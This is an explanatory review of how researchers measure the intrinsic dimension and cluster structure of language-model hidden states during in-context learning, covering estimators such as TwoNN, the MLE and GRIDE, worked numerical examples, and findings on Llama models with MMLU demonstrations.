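# Intrinsic dimension and manifold geometry of language model representations during in-context learning

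## In-context learning and the geometry of hidden states

In in-context learning, a language model performs a task using examples or instructions in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Anything it learns from the examples must therefore be held in the vectors (long lists of numbers) that the network computes as it processes the text. A small line of research treats these vectors as points in space and measures their shape by how many independent directions they spread in and how cleanly they fall into groups. A sharp change in this shape partway through the network might mark where the model infers which task to perform.

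The term "in-context learning" goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. The model was given K worked examples, or demonstrations, followed by a final input, the query, and it continued the text. K was usually between 10 and 100, as many as fit in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). On TriviaQA, a test of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

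*From Compression to Expansion* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two tasks with the same query. For the prompt "a → b, b → c, c →", the right continuation is "d", because the demonstrations map each letter to the next one in the alphabet. For "a → A, b → B, c →", it is "C", because they map each letter to its capital. The model's weights are also the same in both cases and only the demonstrations differ, so by the time the model predicts what follows the last arrow, it must have computed something from them that distinguishes the two tasks.

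### From the prompt to the last-token state

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, first turns each token into a vector and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, set out what one layer does to one token:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + \sum_j a_{i,j}^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

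The vector $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$. Each $a_{i,j}^{\ell}$ is the output of one attention head, a component that brings in information from token $i$ and the tokens before it, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of a small network that processes each token separately. Each layer adds these outputs to the vector it receives and passes on the sum. Llama-3-8B, which several of the geometric studies use, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 4,096 numbers (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

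After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by an output matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and its prediction comes from those scores. This is one reason most studies use the last token's hidden state, which in the letter example is the final arrow's. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) give another reason in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token has access to the whole prompt.

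The last-token position collects information about the task from the demonstrations, but by the last layer it has to encode a specific answer. For example, two next-letter prompts, one ending in c and one in p, share a task but need different answers. A measurement on last-token states may therefore reflect either the task or the answer.

### Building a point cloud

Each prompt yields one such vector per layer, and a single vector has no shape, so researchers run many prompts and collect the vectors from the same layer and position. Janapati and Ji (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, wrote 5,000 prompts for each dataset they studied, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With Llama-3-8B, this gives a point cloud at every layer, made up of 5,000 points with 4,096 coordinates each. They estimated each cloud's intrinsic dimension, the number of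 independent directions in which the points vary locally, which can be far below 4,096. (A thread coiled in a box takes three coordinates to describe, but its intrinsic dimension is one because you can only move forwards or back along it.) They then plotted the estimates against the layer, drawing curves for values of K from 0 to 20.

The meaning of such a curve depends on what changes between prompts. Janapati and Ji paired each query with demonstrations drawn at random from a pool of 1,000 training examples, so both the query and the demonstrations vary across the cloud. If the dimension falls, the model may be treating different demonstrations more alike or different queries more alike, and we can't tell which from the dimension alone.

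Jiang and colleagues removed one of those sources by keeping the query fixed. For each of five letter tasks, they varied only the demonstrations across 100 prompts with K = 15. Two points from the same task then differ only because the model received different examples of the same rule. If the network has extracted the rule by some layer and discarded the particular examples, the points at that layer should lie almost on top of each other. However, fixing both the task and the query also fixes the right answer, so a tight cluster could reflect the shared answer as much as the shared rule.

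The choice of tokens also matters. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) built two clouds from the same prompts, one from the last-token states and the other from hidden states averaged over the tokens of the sentence to be classified. Since those tokens come after the demonstrations, the average can reflect how the demonstrations changed the processing of the sentence, before the model gathers its result at the final position. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) used a different kind of cloud, collected while the model wrote solutions to 50 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. It contains one vector per generated token, with up to 30 per question and at most 1,500 in total. Many of those points are successive steps of the same answer, so a dimension estimated from them describes how the hidden states change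 as the model writes and is hard to compare with a dimension estimated from one vector per prompt.

Even studies that use only the last token can read its hidden state at different points in the layer. Doimo and colleagues read it after the normalisation step that opens each layer, while Kirsanov and colleagues used the running sum itself. Normalisation rescales vectors, which can alter the distances between them, and most of these measures are computed from those distances.

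The studies also differ in which points they group together. Doimo and colleagues put 9,181 MMLU questions from 57 subjects, with at most 200 per subject, into one cloud and looked for clusters. Jiang and colleagues included several tasks in each cloud, so the spread within a task can be compared with the distance between tasks. Kirsanov and colleagues grouped their sentences by label, so all the sentences marked "Joy" form one category manifold and all those marked "Anger" form another. Each sentence in their main dataset has three labels, for sentiment, topic and intent, with five categories of each, so the same points can be grouped in three ways. A layer may separate the sentiments well but leave the topics mixed together.

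### Recognising a task and learning one

"Inferring the task" can mean recognizing a task that appeared often in pretraining or learning a mapping that never appeared there. In the first case, the demonstrations only have to indicate which known task applies, while in the second they have to define the mapping. Brown and colleagues noted this ambiguity in a footnote and used their term without committing to either meaning.

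*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that when training covers a fixed list of tasks, the ideal strategy for the training objective is to treat every new prompt as one of those tasks, which fails on any task outside the list. The paper also studied kernel methods, a simpler class of learning algorithm than neural networks, on in-context linear regression. With little data, they learned the average training task. With more data, they approximated a solution that also handles new tasks, and with still more, they memorised the training tasks. So, at least in this toy setting, retrieving a task from the list need not be an early stage that a learner outgrows.

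For language models the standard test comes from Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. They define task recognition as what a model can do from the inputs and the labels in the demonstrations without using the pairing between them:

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

In task recognition, a model identifies a familiar task from the prompt. A few film reviews and the labels "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification, regardless of which label goes with which review. In task learning, the model learns a new mapping from the example pairs. To separate the two, Pan and colleagues tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets with three kinds of label. Correct labels allow both abilities to work. Random labels remove the link between inputs and labels,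 so only recognition can work. Abstract labels, such as numbers reassigned for each prompt, keep that link but have no familiar meaning, so the model must learn the mapping.

With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as model size and the number of demonstrations (K) increased. It was still above chance, and even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points with eight demonstrations. With abstract labels, accuracy rose with both model size and K, and the largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 demonstrations to match their accuracy with ordinary labels. These results are good evidence for two effects that scale differently. It is less certain that the effects come from two mechanisms. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might handle abstract labels by mapping the pattern to something it learned in pretraining, which would be an advanced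 form of recognition. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with weaker in-context learning.

Yang and colleagues looked for recognition and learning inside the network, in six models with K = 8. They define recognition more narrowly than Pan does, as identifying only the possible labels, so a model with recognition alone would guess among them. They scored every attention head for recognition by how strongly its output points into the subspace spanned by the labels' output vectors, and for learning by how far it favours the correct label within that subspace. In Llama-3-8B, switching off the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Switching off the top learning heads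 lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid labels by only about 10%.

Geometrically, recognition heads pulled hidden states towards the label subspace, while learning heads rotated them within it towards the correct label. This complicates the search for a single layer of task inference, since the two movements need not occur in the same layer or show up in the same measure. On SST-2, a sentiment dataset, the recognition heads were deeper in the network than the learning heads, the reverse of the expected order.

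Task inference can also be tested by copying a hidden state from one prompt into another. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, illustrate this with demonstrations such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by a dummy query, "Plum →". They copied the last arrow's hidden state at an intermediate layer, then ran the model on another query, "Corn →", without demonstrations, and overwrote the arrow's state at the same layer with the copy. If the model answers "Yellow", the copied vector must carry the rule, because nothing else from the first prompt is present. The dummy query ensures that the vector was not computed from the real query. On their tasks, these "task vectors" preserved about 80–90% of ordinary in-context accuracy, whereas the query alone reached only 10–20%.

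Hendel and colleagues read this as a division of labour, $T([S, x]) = f(x; \mathcal{A}(S))$. The early layers, $\mathcal{A}$, compress the demonstrations $S$ into a vector, and the later ones, $f$, apply that vector to the query $x$. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) turns the idea into a pass mark: a task vector has formed if its accuracy comes close to ordinary in-context accuracy and exceeds accuracy without demonstrations. One can apply that criterion layer by layer, and it involves no geometry, which makes it a useful independent check on the geometric measures. (Jiang and colleagues sometimes use "task vector" more loosely, for the last-token state of any prompt with demonstrations, real query included.)

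A successful transplant shows that a usable description of the task is present at a layer, but it doesn't show much about how the network arrived at it. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes how task vectors emerge and function as poorly understood. A model would also have seen most of the tasks that Hendel and colleagues list, such as antonyms, capital cities and French-to-English translation, in pretraining, so their result is more relevant to how models recognize tasks than to how they learn them.

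### Where the measures come from

Estimating the dimension of a set of points is an old problem in statistics. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) cites Balázs Kégl's 2002 method and Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel's 2004 maximum-likelihood estimator. Janapati and Ji rely mainly on TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017. It uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. Because none of these estimators use labels, they can detect that a cloud of points has become lower-dimensional but not whether the change helps with the task.

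Measures of category separation do use labels, and they grew out of a puzzle about vision. As *Feedforward object-vision models only tolerate small image variations compared to human* recounts, people recognise an object in about a tenth of a second, even though its image on the retina varies greatly with distance, angle and lighting. In 2007, James DiCarlo and David Cox described the difficulty as one of tangled surfaces. According to *Toward a computational theory of manifold untangling*, their idea is that all the views of one object form a curved surface of low dimension, called an object manifold. At the retina, the manifolds of different objects are folded around one another. Successive areas of the visual cortex gradually untangle them, until a simple linear rule can tell the objects apart.

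Manifold capacity measures roughly how many categories a linear rule can separate per dimension of the space, using mathematics from statistical physics. Researchers applied it to the brain and to artificial vision networks, where the categories become progressively easier to separate from layer to layer. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) described its use on large language models as still "nascent". The analogy between vision and language is also imperfect, because a turning face traces a continuous path through its manifold, while nothing comparable connects one joyful sentence to the next. In practice, a language model's category manifold is therefore a finite set of points that share a label.

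If some measure changes sharply in the middle layers, the model may have inferred the task there, or it may have begun to settle on an answer. On MMLU the answer is one of four letters, so settling on one could also draw the points together. The change may also be just as clear at K = 0, where there are no demonstrations to infer anything from. We therefore need to test whether a rise or fall in dimension or spread depends on what the demonstrations convey, and whether it occurs at the layers where independent tests, such as transplanting a task vector, indicate that the model represents the task.

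## Estimating intrinsic dimension from distances between neighbours

To tell whether a cloud of hidden states changes shape between layers, researchers need a measure they can compute from the points alone. They most often use intrinsic dimension (ID), which *Curvature-Aware Radius Shrinkage for Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2026) defines as the smallest number of local coordinates that can describe a surface near any of its points.

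A layer's width sets only an upper limit on the ID, which can rise and fall across layers of the same width. The ID can also differ from the linear dimension, which is the number of straight axes needed to contain the points. A sheet of paper rolled into a scroll has an ID of two but a linear dimension of three, because the paper curves.

In work on fine-tuning, "intrinsic dimension" describes a model's weights instead. Janapati and Ji cite a 2020 study by Aghajanyan and colleagues, who showed that fine-tuning can often get close to the best performance by adjusting a large language model's parameters only within a low-dimensional subspace. That dimension counts the directions in which the weights change, so it does not apply to in-context learning, which leaves the weights unchanged.

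### TwoNN: the ratio of two distances

The TwoNN estimator, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, relies on how volume grows with distance. In d dimensions, a ball of radius r has volume

$$V = \omega_d\, r^d$$

where $\omega_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Doubling the radius doubles the volume on a line, quadruples it on a plane and multiplies it by 1,024 in ten dimensions. If points fill the space evenly, the number of points inside the ball grows in the same way. In high dimensions a small step outwards therefore takes in many more points, and a point's first few neighbours tend to lie at almost the same distance from it.

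For each point, let $r_1$ be the distance to its nearest neighbour, $r_2$ the distance to its second nearest, and $\mu = r_2/r_1$. This ratio is always at least 1. Now take the ball around the point that reaches exactly to the second neighbour. Only the first neighbour lies inside it, and if the density is constant, that neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The ratio exceeds some value x when the first neighbour lies within $r_2/x$ of the centre, and a ball of that radius takes up a fraction $x^{-d}$ of the larger one. So

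$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}, \qquad x \geq 1$$

This is a Pareto law with exponent d. The median ratio should be 2 on a line, about 1.41 on a plane, and about 1.06 in 12 dimensions.

Facco and colleagues derive the same law from the volumes of shells. The ball out to the first neighbour has volume $\Delta v_1 = \omega_d r_1^d$, and the shell between the two neighbours has volume $\Delta v_2 = \omega_d (r_2^d - r_1^d)$. At constant density $\rho$, the two volumes are independent draws from an exponential distribution with rate $\rho$. Their ratio, $R = \Delta v_2/\Delta v_1$, exceeds any value $s \geq 0$ with probability $1/(1+s)$. Since $R = \mu^d - 1$, $\mu$ follows the Pareto law. The density $\rho$ cancels in the ratio, so one part of a cloud can be ten times as dense as another and still produce the same distribution of ratios, as long as the density is roughly constant between each point and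 its second neighbour.

There are two common ways to get d from the ratios. Facco and colleagues take logarithms of the law, which gives

$$-\log\left(1 - F(\mu)\right) = d \log \mu$$

where F(μ) is the share of ratios no larger than μ. They sort the observed ratios, plot the left side against log μ, and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimate of d.

The alternative is maximum likelihood, which picks the d that makes the observed ratios most probable. The Pareto density is $d\mu^{-d-1}$, so the log-likelihood of N ratios is $N \log d - (d+1)\sum \log \mu_i$. Setting its derivative with respect to d to zero gives

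$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \mu_i}$$

Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2026) use this form in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification*. In *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022) replace N with N − 1, which removes a small upward bias but barely changes the estimate when there are thousands of points.

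### A worked example

Suppose five points have the ratios 1.05, 1.10, 1.02, 1.20 and 1.08. Their natural logarithms are 0.049, 0.095, 0.020, 0.182 and 0.077, which add up to about 0.423. Dividing 5 by 0.423 gives an intrinsic dimension of about 11.8.

The ratio of 1.20 supplies over 40% of that sum, so the estimate of 11.8 depends heavily on it. If that ratio were 1.50, the sum would rise to 0.646 and the estimate would fall to 7.7. If it were 1.05, the estimate would rise to 17.3. Changing the smallest ratio from 1.02 to 1.01 would only raise the estimate to 12.1.

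With so few points, the estimate also depends on the choice of formula. Using N − 1 gives 9.5. The line fit gives 14.2, but it has to leave out the largest ratio, because F equals 1 there and log(1 − F) is infinite. Changing that ratio from 1.20 to 1.50 would therefore not affect the fitted line. Denti and colleagues' formula for the uncertainty gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 24 for these five ratios. With 5,000 points, the number Janapati and Ji used, the same formula gives an interval of about 3% either side of the estimate, assuming the ratios are independent.

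Extreme ratios can distort the fit even in large samples. Facco and colleagues generated 2,500 points in 20 dimensions from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few points lie very far from the rest. Fitting the line to all the ratios gave an ID of 6.05, and dropping the largest 10% raised it to 22.16. The same cut made little difference on better-behaved data. The estimate for a 14-dimensional cube went from 14.09 to 13.91, and the estimate for a scroll like the one above stayed at 2.01. They adopted the cut as standard, but whether a "TwoNN" figure includes the largest tenth of the ratios depends on the implementation.

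### Using more neighbours

TwoNN uses only the distances to a point's first two neighbours. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, had already proposed an estimator that uses every neighbour up to rank k. Papers on language models usually call it "the MLE", although the TwoNN formula above is also a maximum likelihood estimator.

The reasoning is similar. Take the ball that reaches to a point's k-th neighbour, at distance $r_k$. The k − 1 closer neighbours are equally likely to be anywhere inside it, so for each of them the volume fraction $(r_j/r_k)^d$ behaves like a random number between 0 and 1. The negative logarithm of such a number averages 1. The average of $d \log(r_k/r_j)$ over those neighbours should then also be close to 1, and solving for d gives an estimate for the point x:

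$$\hat{d}_k(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \log \frac{r_k(x)}{r_j(x)}\right]^{-1}$$

An estimate from one point is noisy. Levina and Bickel approximate its standard deviation as about a quarter of d, even at k = 20. They therefore averaged the estimates over all points, and then over every k from 10 to 20. The result was 2.1 for 1,000 points on a scroll.

The estimate depends on how one combines the points. Levina and Bickel average the individual estimates. In a 2005 comment, David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed averaging the quantities inside the brackets over all points and inverting only at the end. At k = 2, the formula reduces to $1/\log \mu$, so the five ratios from the worked example give individual estimates of 20.5, 10.5, 50.5, 5.5 and 13.0. Their average is 20.0, whereas inverting at the end gives 11.8, the same as TwoNN. The gap is large because a single ratio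 close to 1 produces a huge individual estimate, and it narrows considerably at the ranks that Levina and Bickel chose. Papers that combine the points differently can therefore report different MLEs for the same hidden states. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* inverts at the end.

GRIDE (generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator) goes back to using one ratio per point but takes it from more distant neighbours. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) worked out the mathematics in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*. Their result covers any two ranks, but in practice they use k and 2k, so $\mu_k = r_{2k}/r_k$. The ball reaching a point's 2k-th neighbour holds about twice as many points as the ball reaching its k-th, so it should have about twice the volume. This makes $\mu_k^d$ close to 2 and d roughly $\log 2/\log \mu_k$. If a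 typical point's 16th neighbour is at distance 10 and its 32nd at 10.6, the ID is about 12.

The exact density of the ratio is

$$f(\mu_k) = \frac{d\,(\mu_k^d - 1)^{k-1}}{B(k,k)\;\mu_k^{(2k-1)d+1}}$$

where B(k, k), the Beta function, is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. There is no closed formula for the best d, so a computer searches for the value that makes all the observed ratios most probable. At k = 1, the density reduces to the Pareto law, which makes TwoNN a special case of GRIDE.

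Using more distant neighbours helps when the data are noisy. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points on a spiral in three dimensions and added random noise to each coordinate. The spiral has an ID of 1, but TwoNN gave 2.99 because at short distances the noise spreads the points in all three directions. GRIDE gave 3.01 with ranks 2 and 4. Its estimate fell to 2.70 at ranks 100 and 200, to 1.56 at 250 and 500, and to 0.997 at 750 and 1,500, where the distances along the spiral were large compared with the noise.

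An older way to reach larger distances is to discard points so that each remaining point's nearest neighbours are farther away, but this makes the estimate less precise. When Denti and colleagues applied TwoNN to only a thousandth of the spiral's points, the estimate was 1.71, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 4.37. GRIDE keeps all the points and varies k instead.

### Choosing k from a flat stretch

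The spiral's dimension was known in advance, but the dimension of a set of hidden states isn't. The spiral estimates also kept falling as k grew, so they alone don't show which k to use. The usual approach is to plot the estimate against k and look for a range where it stays flat. If the points fill a d-dimensional surface over some range of distances, every k whose neighbours lie within those distances should give about the same d. A value that appears at only a single k may reflect only the choice of k.

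Denti and colleagues tested this on 50,000 points spread over a plane, with noise added at right angles to it. The estimate was about 2.85 when the neighbours were about as far apart as the noise was wide. It fell as the distances increased, then levelled off near 2. They also tried outer ranks 20 and 50 times the inner one, and the estimate then reached 2.1 at average neighbour distances of 0.14 and 0.18, compared with 0.08 for an outer rank twice the inner one. The flat stretch was therefore longest, and easiest to find, with ranks k and 2k.

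A larger k is not always better. The derivation requires roughly constant density out to the most distant neighbour it uses, which is less likely over a wider region. The surface may also bend noticeably at large distances. Di Noia and colleagues point out that this curvature can make the ID look too high, just as noise does at short distances, and they warn that quoting an ID without its scale can mislead. Their method widens each point's neighbourhood until a statistical test rejects constant density, so k can differ from point to point.

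Doimo and colleagues chose k = 16 for their point clouds of MMLU questions by looking for a range of k over which the ID estimate changed little, so their estimates use the distances to the 16th and 32nd neighbours. Janapati and Ji checked that their TwoNN estimates correlated with the MLE. Such a correlation can support the shape of the ID curve across layers but not the ID values themselves, because two correlated estimators can still give different values. These values also depend on sample size and have biases that grow with dimension.

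### The participation ratio

The participation ratio measures linear dimension. It starts from principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular straight axes ordered by how much the cloud varies along them. If the variances along these axes are $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$, then

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

A point cloud with equal variance along m axes and none along the others has a participation ratio of m. If nearly all the variance lies along one axis, the ratio is close to 1.

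On curved shapes it can far exceed the ID. Consider a line that winds through 50 dimensions, with its position given by a single number t between 0 and 2π:

$$x(t) = (\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t,\ \ldots,\ \cos 25t,\ \sin 25t)$$

If the values of t are spread evenly, each coordinate has a variance of ½ and no two are correlated. The participation ratio is then $(50 \times \tfrac{1}{2})^2 / (50 \times \tfrac{1}{4}) = 50$, the largest value possible in this space. Yet t alone determines the position, so the ID is 1. With 5,000 points on the line, the stretch between neighbours is almost straight, so TwoNN would return a value near 1. Both values are correct but measure different things, since describing the whole line with straight axes does take 50 of them. Levina and Bickel likewise object to estimating ID from principal components, saying that it fails on nonlinear surfaces.

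The participation ratio can also fall below the nearest-neighbour estimate. Levina and Bickel generated points in five dimensions and gradually increased the correlation between the coordinates, which stretches a round cloud into a long, thin one. Their estimate barely changed until the correlation was very close to 1, because each point's neighbours were still spread in all five directions. The participation ratio falls much sooner. At a correlation of 0.5, the variances along the five principal axes are 3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the ratio has already halved from 5 to 2.5. If a language model stretches its hidden states along one axis, such as the one separating "positive" from "negative", the participation ratio can therefore fall sharply while the ID stays the same.

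### Rescaling and clusters

Multiplying every vector in a cloud by the same number multiplies every distance by that number and leaves the ratios unchanged. TwoNN, the MLE and GRIDE all use only ratios, so rescaling a cloud has no effect on its estimated ID. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, includes this among the properties that any sensible estimator should have, along with invariance to rotating or shifting the cloud. (It does not cover the normalisation step inside a transformer layer, which rescales each vector by a different factor.)

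A model can therefore compress its representations without lowering their ID. Suppose a set of prompts all teach the same letter rule with different demonstrations, and the cloud of their representations shrinks uniformly towards its centre to a hundredth of its former size. The model's representations of the prompts are then nearly indistinguishable, and any measure of spread will drop, but the ID will not change. For the ID to fall, the cloud has to shrink more in some directions than in others, until the variation in those directions is small even compared with the distances between neighbours.

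The ID of a cloud made of clusters depends on the scale. For example, tight, ten-dimensional balls of points might be arranged like beads along a straight string. When k is small, a point's neighbours all belong to its own bead, and the ID is about 10. When k is large enough that the k-th and 2k-th neighbours both lie several beads away, the ID is close to 1, because only the direction along the string matters at that distance. For intermediate k, the k-th neighbour may be inside the bead and the 2k-th outside it. If the 2k-th is ten times as far away as the k-th, the estimate is about log 2/log 10, or 0.3, which is well below the dimension of both the beads and the string.

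Hidden states can have this structure. In the early layers of Llama-3-8B, Doimo and colleagues found between 60 and 70 clusters of MMLU questions when the prompt included demonstrations. With 9,181 questions, each cluster has about 140 points on average, so the 16th and 32nd neighbours of a typical point probably belong to its own cluster. The ID then mostly measures how questions vary within a cluster and would reflect little of how the clusters are arranged. If clusters merge or break up between two layers, the same k can measure a different level of structure, so the ID can change even if the number of directions within each original cluster stays the same.

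## Intrinsic dimension across layers as demonstrations are added

Researchers saw ID rise and then fall with depth in other kinds of network before they measured it during in-context learning. In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues reported that in convolutional networks trained to classify images, ID climbs in the early layers and declines in the later ones. According to Doimo and colleagues, the peak lies between layers that discard low-level features such as brightness and layers that extract the concepts needed for classification. Valeriani and colleagues found two peaks in transformers trained to generate images, separated by layers with lower ID and rich semantic features. In language models, Cheng and colleagues (2024) associated an ID peak with a shift from surface features of the text to its syntax and meaning. Image classifiers show a peak without receiving any demonstrations, so a peak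 alone can't show that a model has inferred a task from them. The change in the curve as K increases is more informative.

### The peak in the middle layers

Doimo and colleagues measured that change in six models: Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Llama-3 with 8 and 70 billion, and Mistral-7B. They ran their 9,181 MMLU questions with K = 0, 1, 2 and 5 demonstrations, taken from a separate part of MMLU that has five worked examples per subject. The only departure from standard practice they mention is that they don't fix the order of the examples, so each question evidently follows examples from its own subject. At K = 5, all the astronomy prompts, for example, would then contain the same five examples in varying orders.

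Each intrinsic dimension (ID) curve is smoothed by averaging over pairs of consecutive layers. In Llama-3-8B, the ID starts at 2.5 after the first attention block, peaks around layer 16 of 32, and drops sharply over the next three layers. The peak is 14 with no demonstrations and 16.5 with five. In a fine-tuned copy tested without demonstrations, the peak is 21. Near the output, the ID keeps falling slowly if the prompt contains demonstrations but rises again if it doesn't.

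Llama-3-8B's ID also peaked around layers 15 and 16 on a second dataset of about 6,700 questions, most of them on scientific subjects and the rest on reading comprehension.

However, most of the rise happens without any demonstrations. The ID goes from 2.5 to 14 at K = 0, and five demonstrations raise the peak by only 2.5. A model also has little to infer from examples in MMLU, since each prompt already contains a question and four lettered options. Llama-3-8B answered 62.1% of the questions correctly at K = 0 and 65.1% at K = 5.

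The Llama-2 models had a less pronounced peak, and Llama-2-7B, the least accurate of the six, had none. But Llama-2-7B's accuracy improved the most with demonstrations, from 37.5% to 45.9%. If the peak marked the layer at which a model infers its task from the examples, Llama-2-7B should have had one of the clearest peaks. Some of its gain may have come from learning the answer format, but that is also part of inferring the task.

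### Clusters by subject, then by answer

In the same study, Doimo and colleagues examined how the points group together. They estimated the density around each point from the distance to its 16th neighbour and treated each local maximum of density as the centre of a cluster. They then merged two clusters when a statistical test could not distinguish their peaks from the dip between them. This method needs neither labels nor a preset number of clusters.

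To compare the clusters with the 57 MMLU subjects, they used the adjusted Rand index (ARI). It considers every pair of points and asks whether the two groupings agree, either by putting both points in the same group or by separating them. If A is the number of pairs on which they agree, P the total number of pairs, and E the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{A - E}{P - E}$$

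An ARI of 0 means the match is no better than chance, and an ARI of 1 means the groupings are identical.

In Llama-3-8B, the highest adjusted Rand index (ARI) between clusters and subjects rose from below 0.27 without demonstrations to 0.82 with five. It reached 0.72 in Llama-3-70B and 0.63 in Mistral. At layer 4 of Llama-3-8B, more than 80% of the points in 75 of the 77 clusters came from a single subject. Clusters for related subjects lay close together, with medicine near biology and mathematics near physics and chemistry. Without demonstrations, there were fewer than 40 clusters, and one of them mixed questions from 26 subjects.

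The contrast remains under a stricter test for merging clusters. With five demonstrations, the number of clusters falls to 57 and the ARI stays at about 0.8. With no demonstrations (K = 0), only 13 clusters remain and the ARI drops to 0.02.

This sorting by subject seems largely separate from the ID peak. It is clearest in layers 3 and 4, long before the ID reaches its maximum, and it moves earlier as demonstrations are added. Llama-2-7B, which has no ID peak, still reached an ARI of 0.76. The subject is also different from the task, because identifying a question as astronomy isn't enough to determine that the answer should be a letter, or which letter is correct.

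After layer 16, the number of clusters in Llama-3-8B falls to between 10 and 20, and some models begin to group questions by answer. This grouping is much clearer after fine-tuning. In the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a few large clusters hold more than 70% of the points between layers 20 and 30, and the most common letter accounts for over 90% of the points in them. The ARI between the clusters and the four answer letters reaches about 0.25. With demonstrations instead of fine-tuning, the ARI stays below 0.05, and one cluster holds 70% of the points in the last layers. In Llama-3-70B, however, the ARI with demonstrations is between 0.35 and 0.40 for much of the second half of the network, close to the fine-tuned value of about 0.45.

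Doimo and colleagues report that late-layer ID is lower in configurations whose clusters match the answers better. They suggest that a model needs fewer features once it starts to encode the letter it will output. If so, a falling ID in the second half of the network indicates that the model is selecting an answer, which it must do whether or not it learned the task from examples.

The explanation fits Llama-3-70B better than Llama-3-8B. In the smaller model, five demonstrations lower the late-layer ID even though its clusters hardly match the answers. The explanation could still hold there, because a linear boundary can separate the four letters without a dip in density between them. The letters could then occupy different parts of one large cluster, and the ARI would not detect the separation.

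### Up to twenty demonstrations

Five demonstrations are too few to tell whether the ID keeps rising. Janapati and Ji tested up to K = 20 demonstrations with Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-13B on MMLU, CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question). They used ten values of K for each of the six combinations of model and dataset.

They summarised each combination's ID curve in a single number,

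$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L-1}\frac{\mathrm{ID}_i + \mathrm{ID}_{i+1}}{2}$$

where L is the number of layers. This is the area under the curve divided by L, and it is close to the average ID over all layers.

The average intrinsic dimension generally rose, with some fluctuation, until K reached about 5 to 10, then levelled off or fell. For Llama-3-8B on MMLU it was highest at K = 5, so the increase that Doimo and colleagues saw between zero and five demonstrations may not continue as more are added.

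In five of the six combinations, the K with the highest average ID also gave the highest or nearly the highest accuracy. Janapati and Ji suggest using the ID peak to choose how many demonstrations to put in a prompt. Accuracy levels off as K grows, however, which weakens this evidence. Averaged over four models, MMLU accuracy was 44.9% at K = 0, 51.1% at K = 2, 52.4% at K = 5 and 53.1% at K = 10. Seven of the ten values of K in the experiment are 5 or more, so a value picked at random would often come close to the best accuracy.

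Reuse of demonstrations is unlikely to explain the plateau. The 5,000 prompts drew on only 1,000 examples, so each example appeared in about 25 prompts at K = 5 and about 100 at K = 20. Sharing examples might by itself have made the prompts' hidden states similar. Janapati and Ji therefore repeated the experiment on larger datasets without using any demonstration in more than one prompt, which takes 100,000 different examples at K = 20. The ID again rose and then broadly levelled off. (Their text lists CommonsenseQA, QNLI and AG News for this check, but the appendix plots AG News, QNLI and QQP.)

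They hypothesize that more demonstrations allow the model to capture the task better, which makes its representations of different inputs more similar. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) provides some support, reporting that the spread within tasks, relative to the distance between them, falls at every layer as K grows. However, greater similarity lowers the ID only if the cloud of representations shrinks unevenly.

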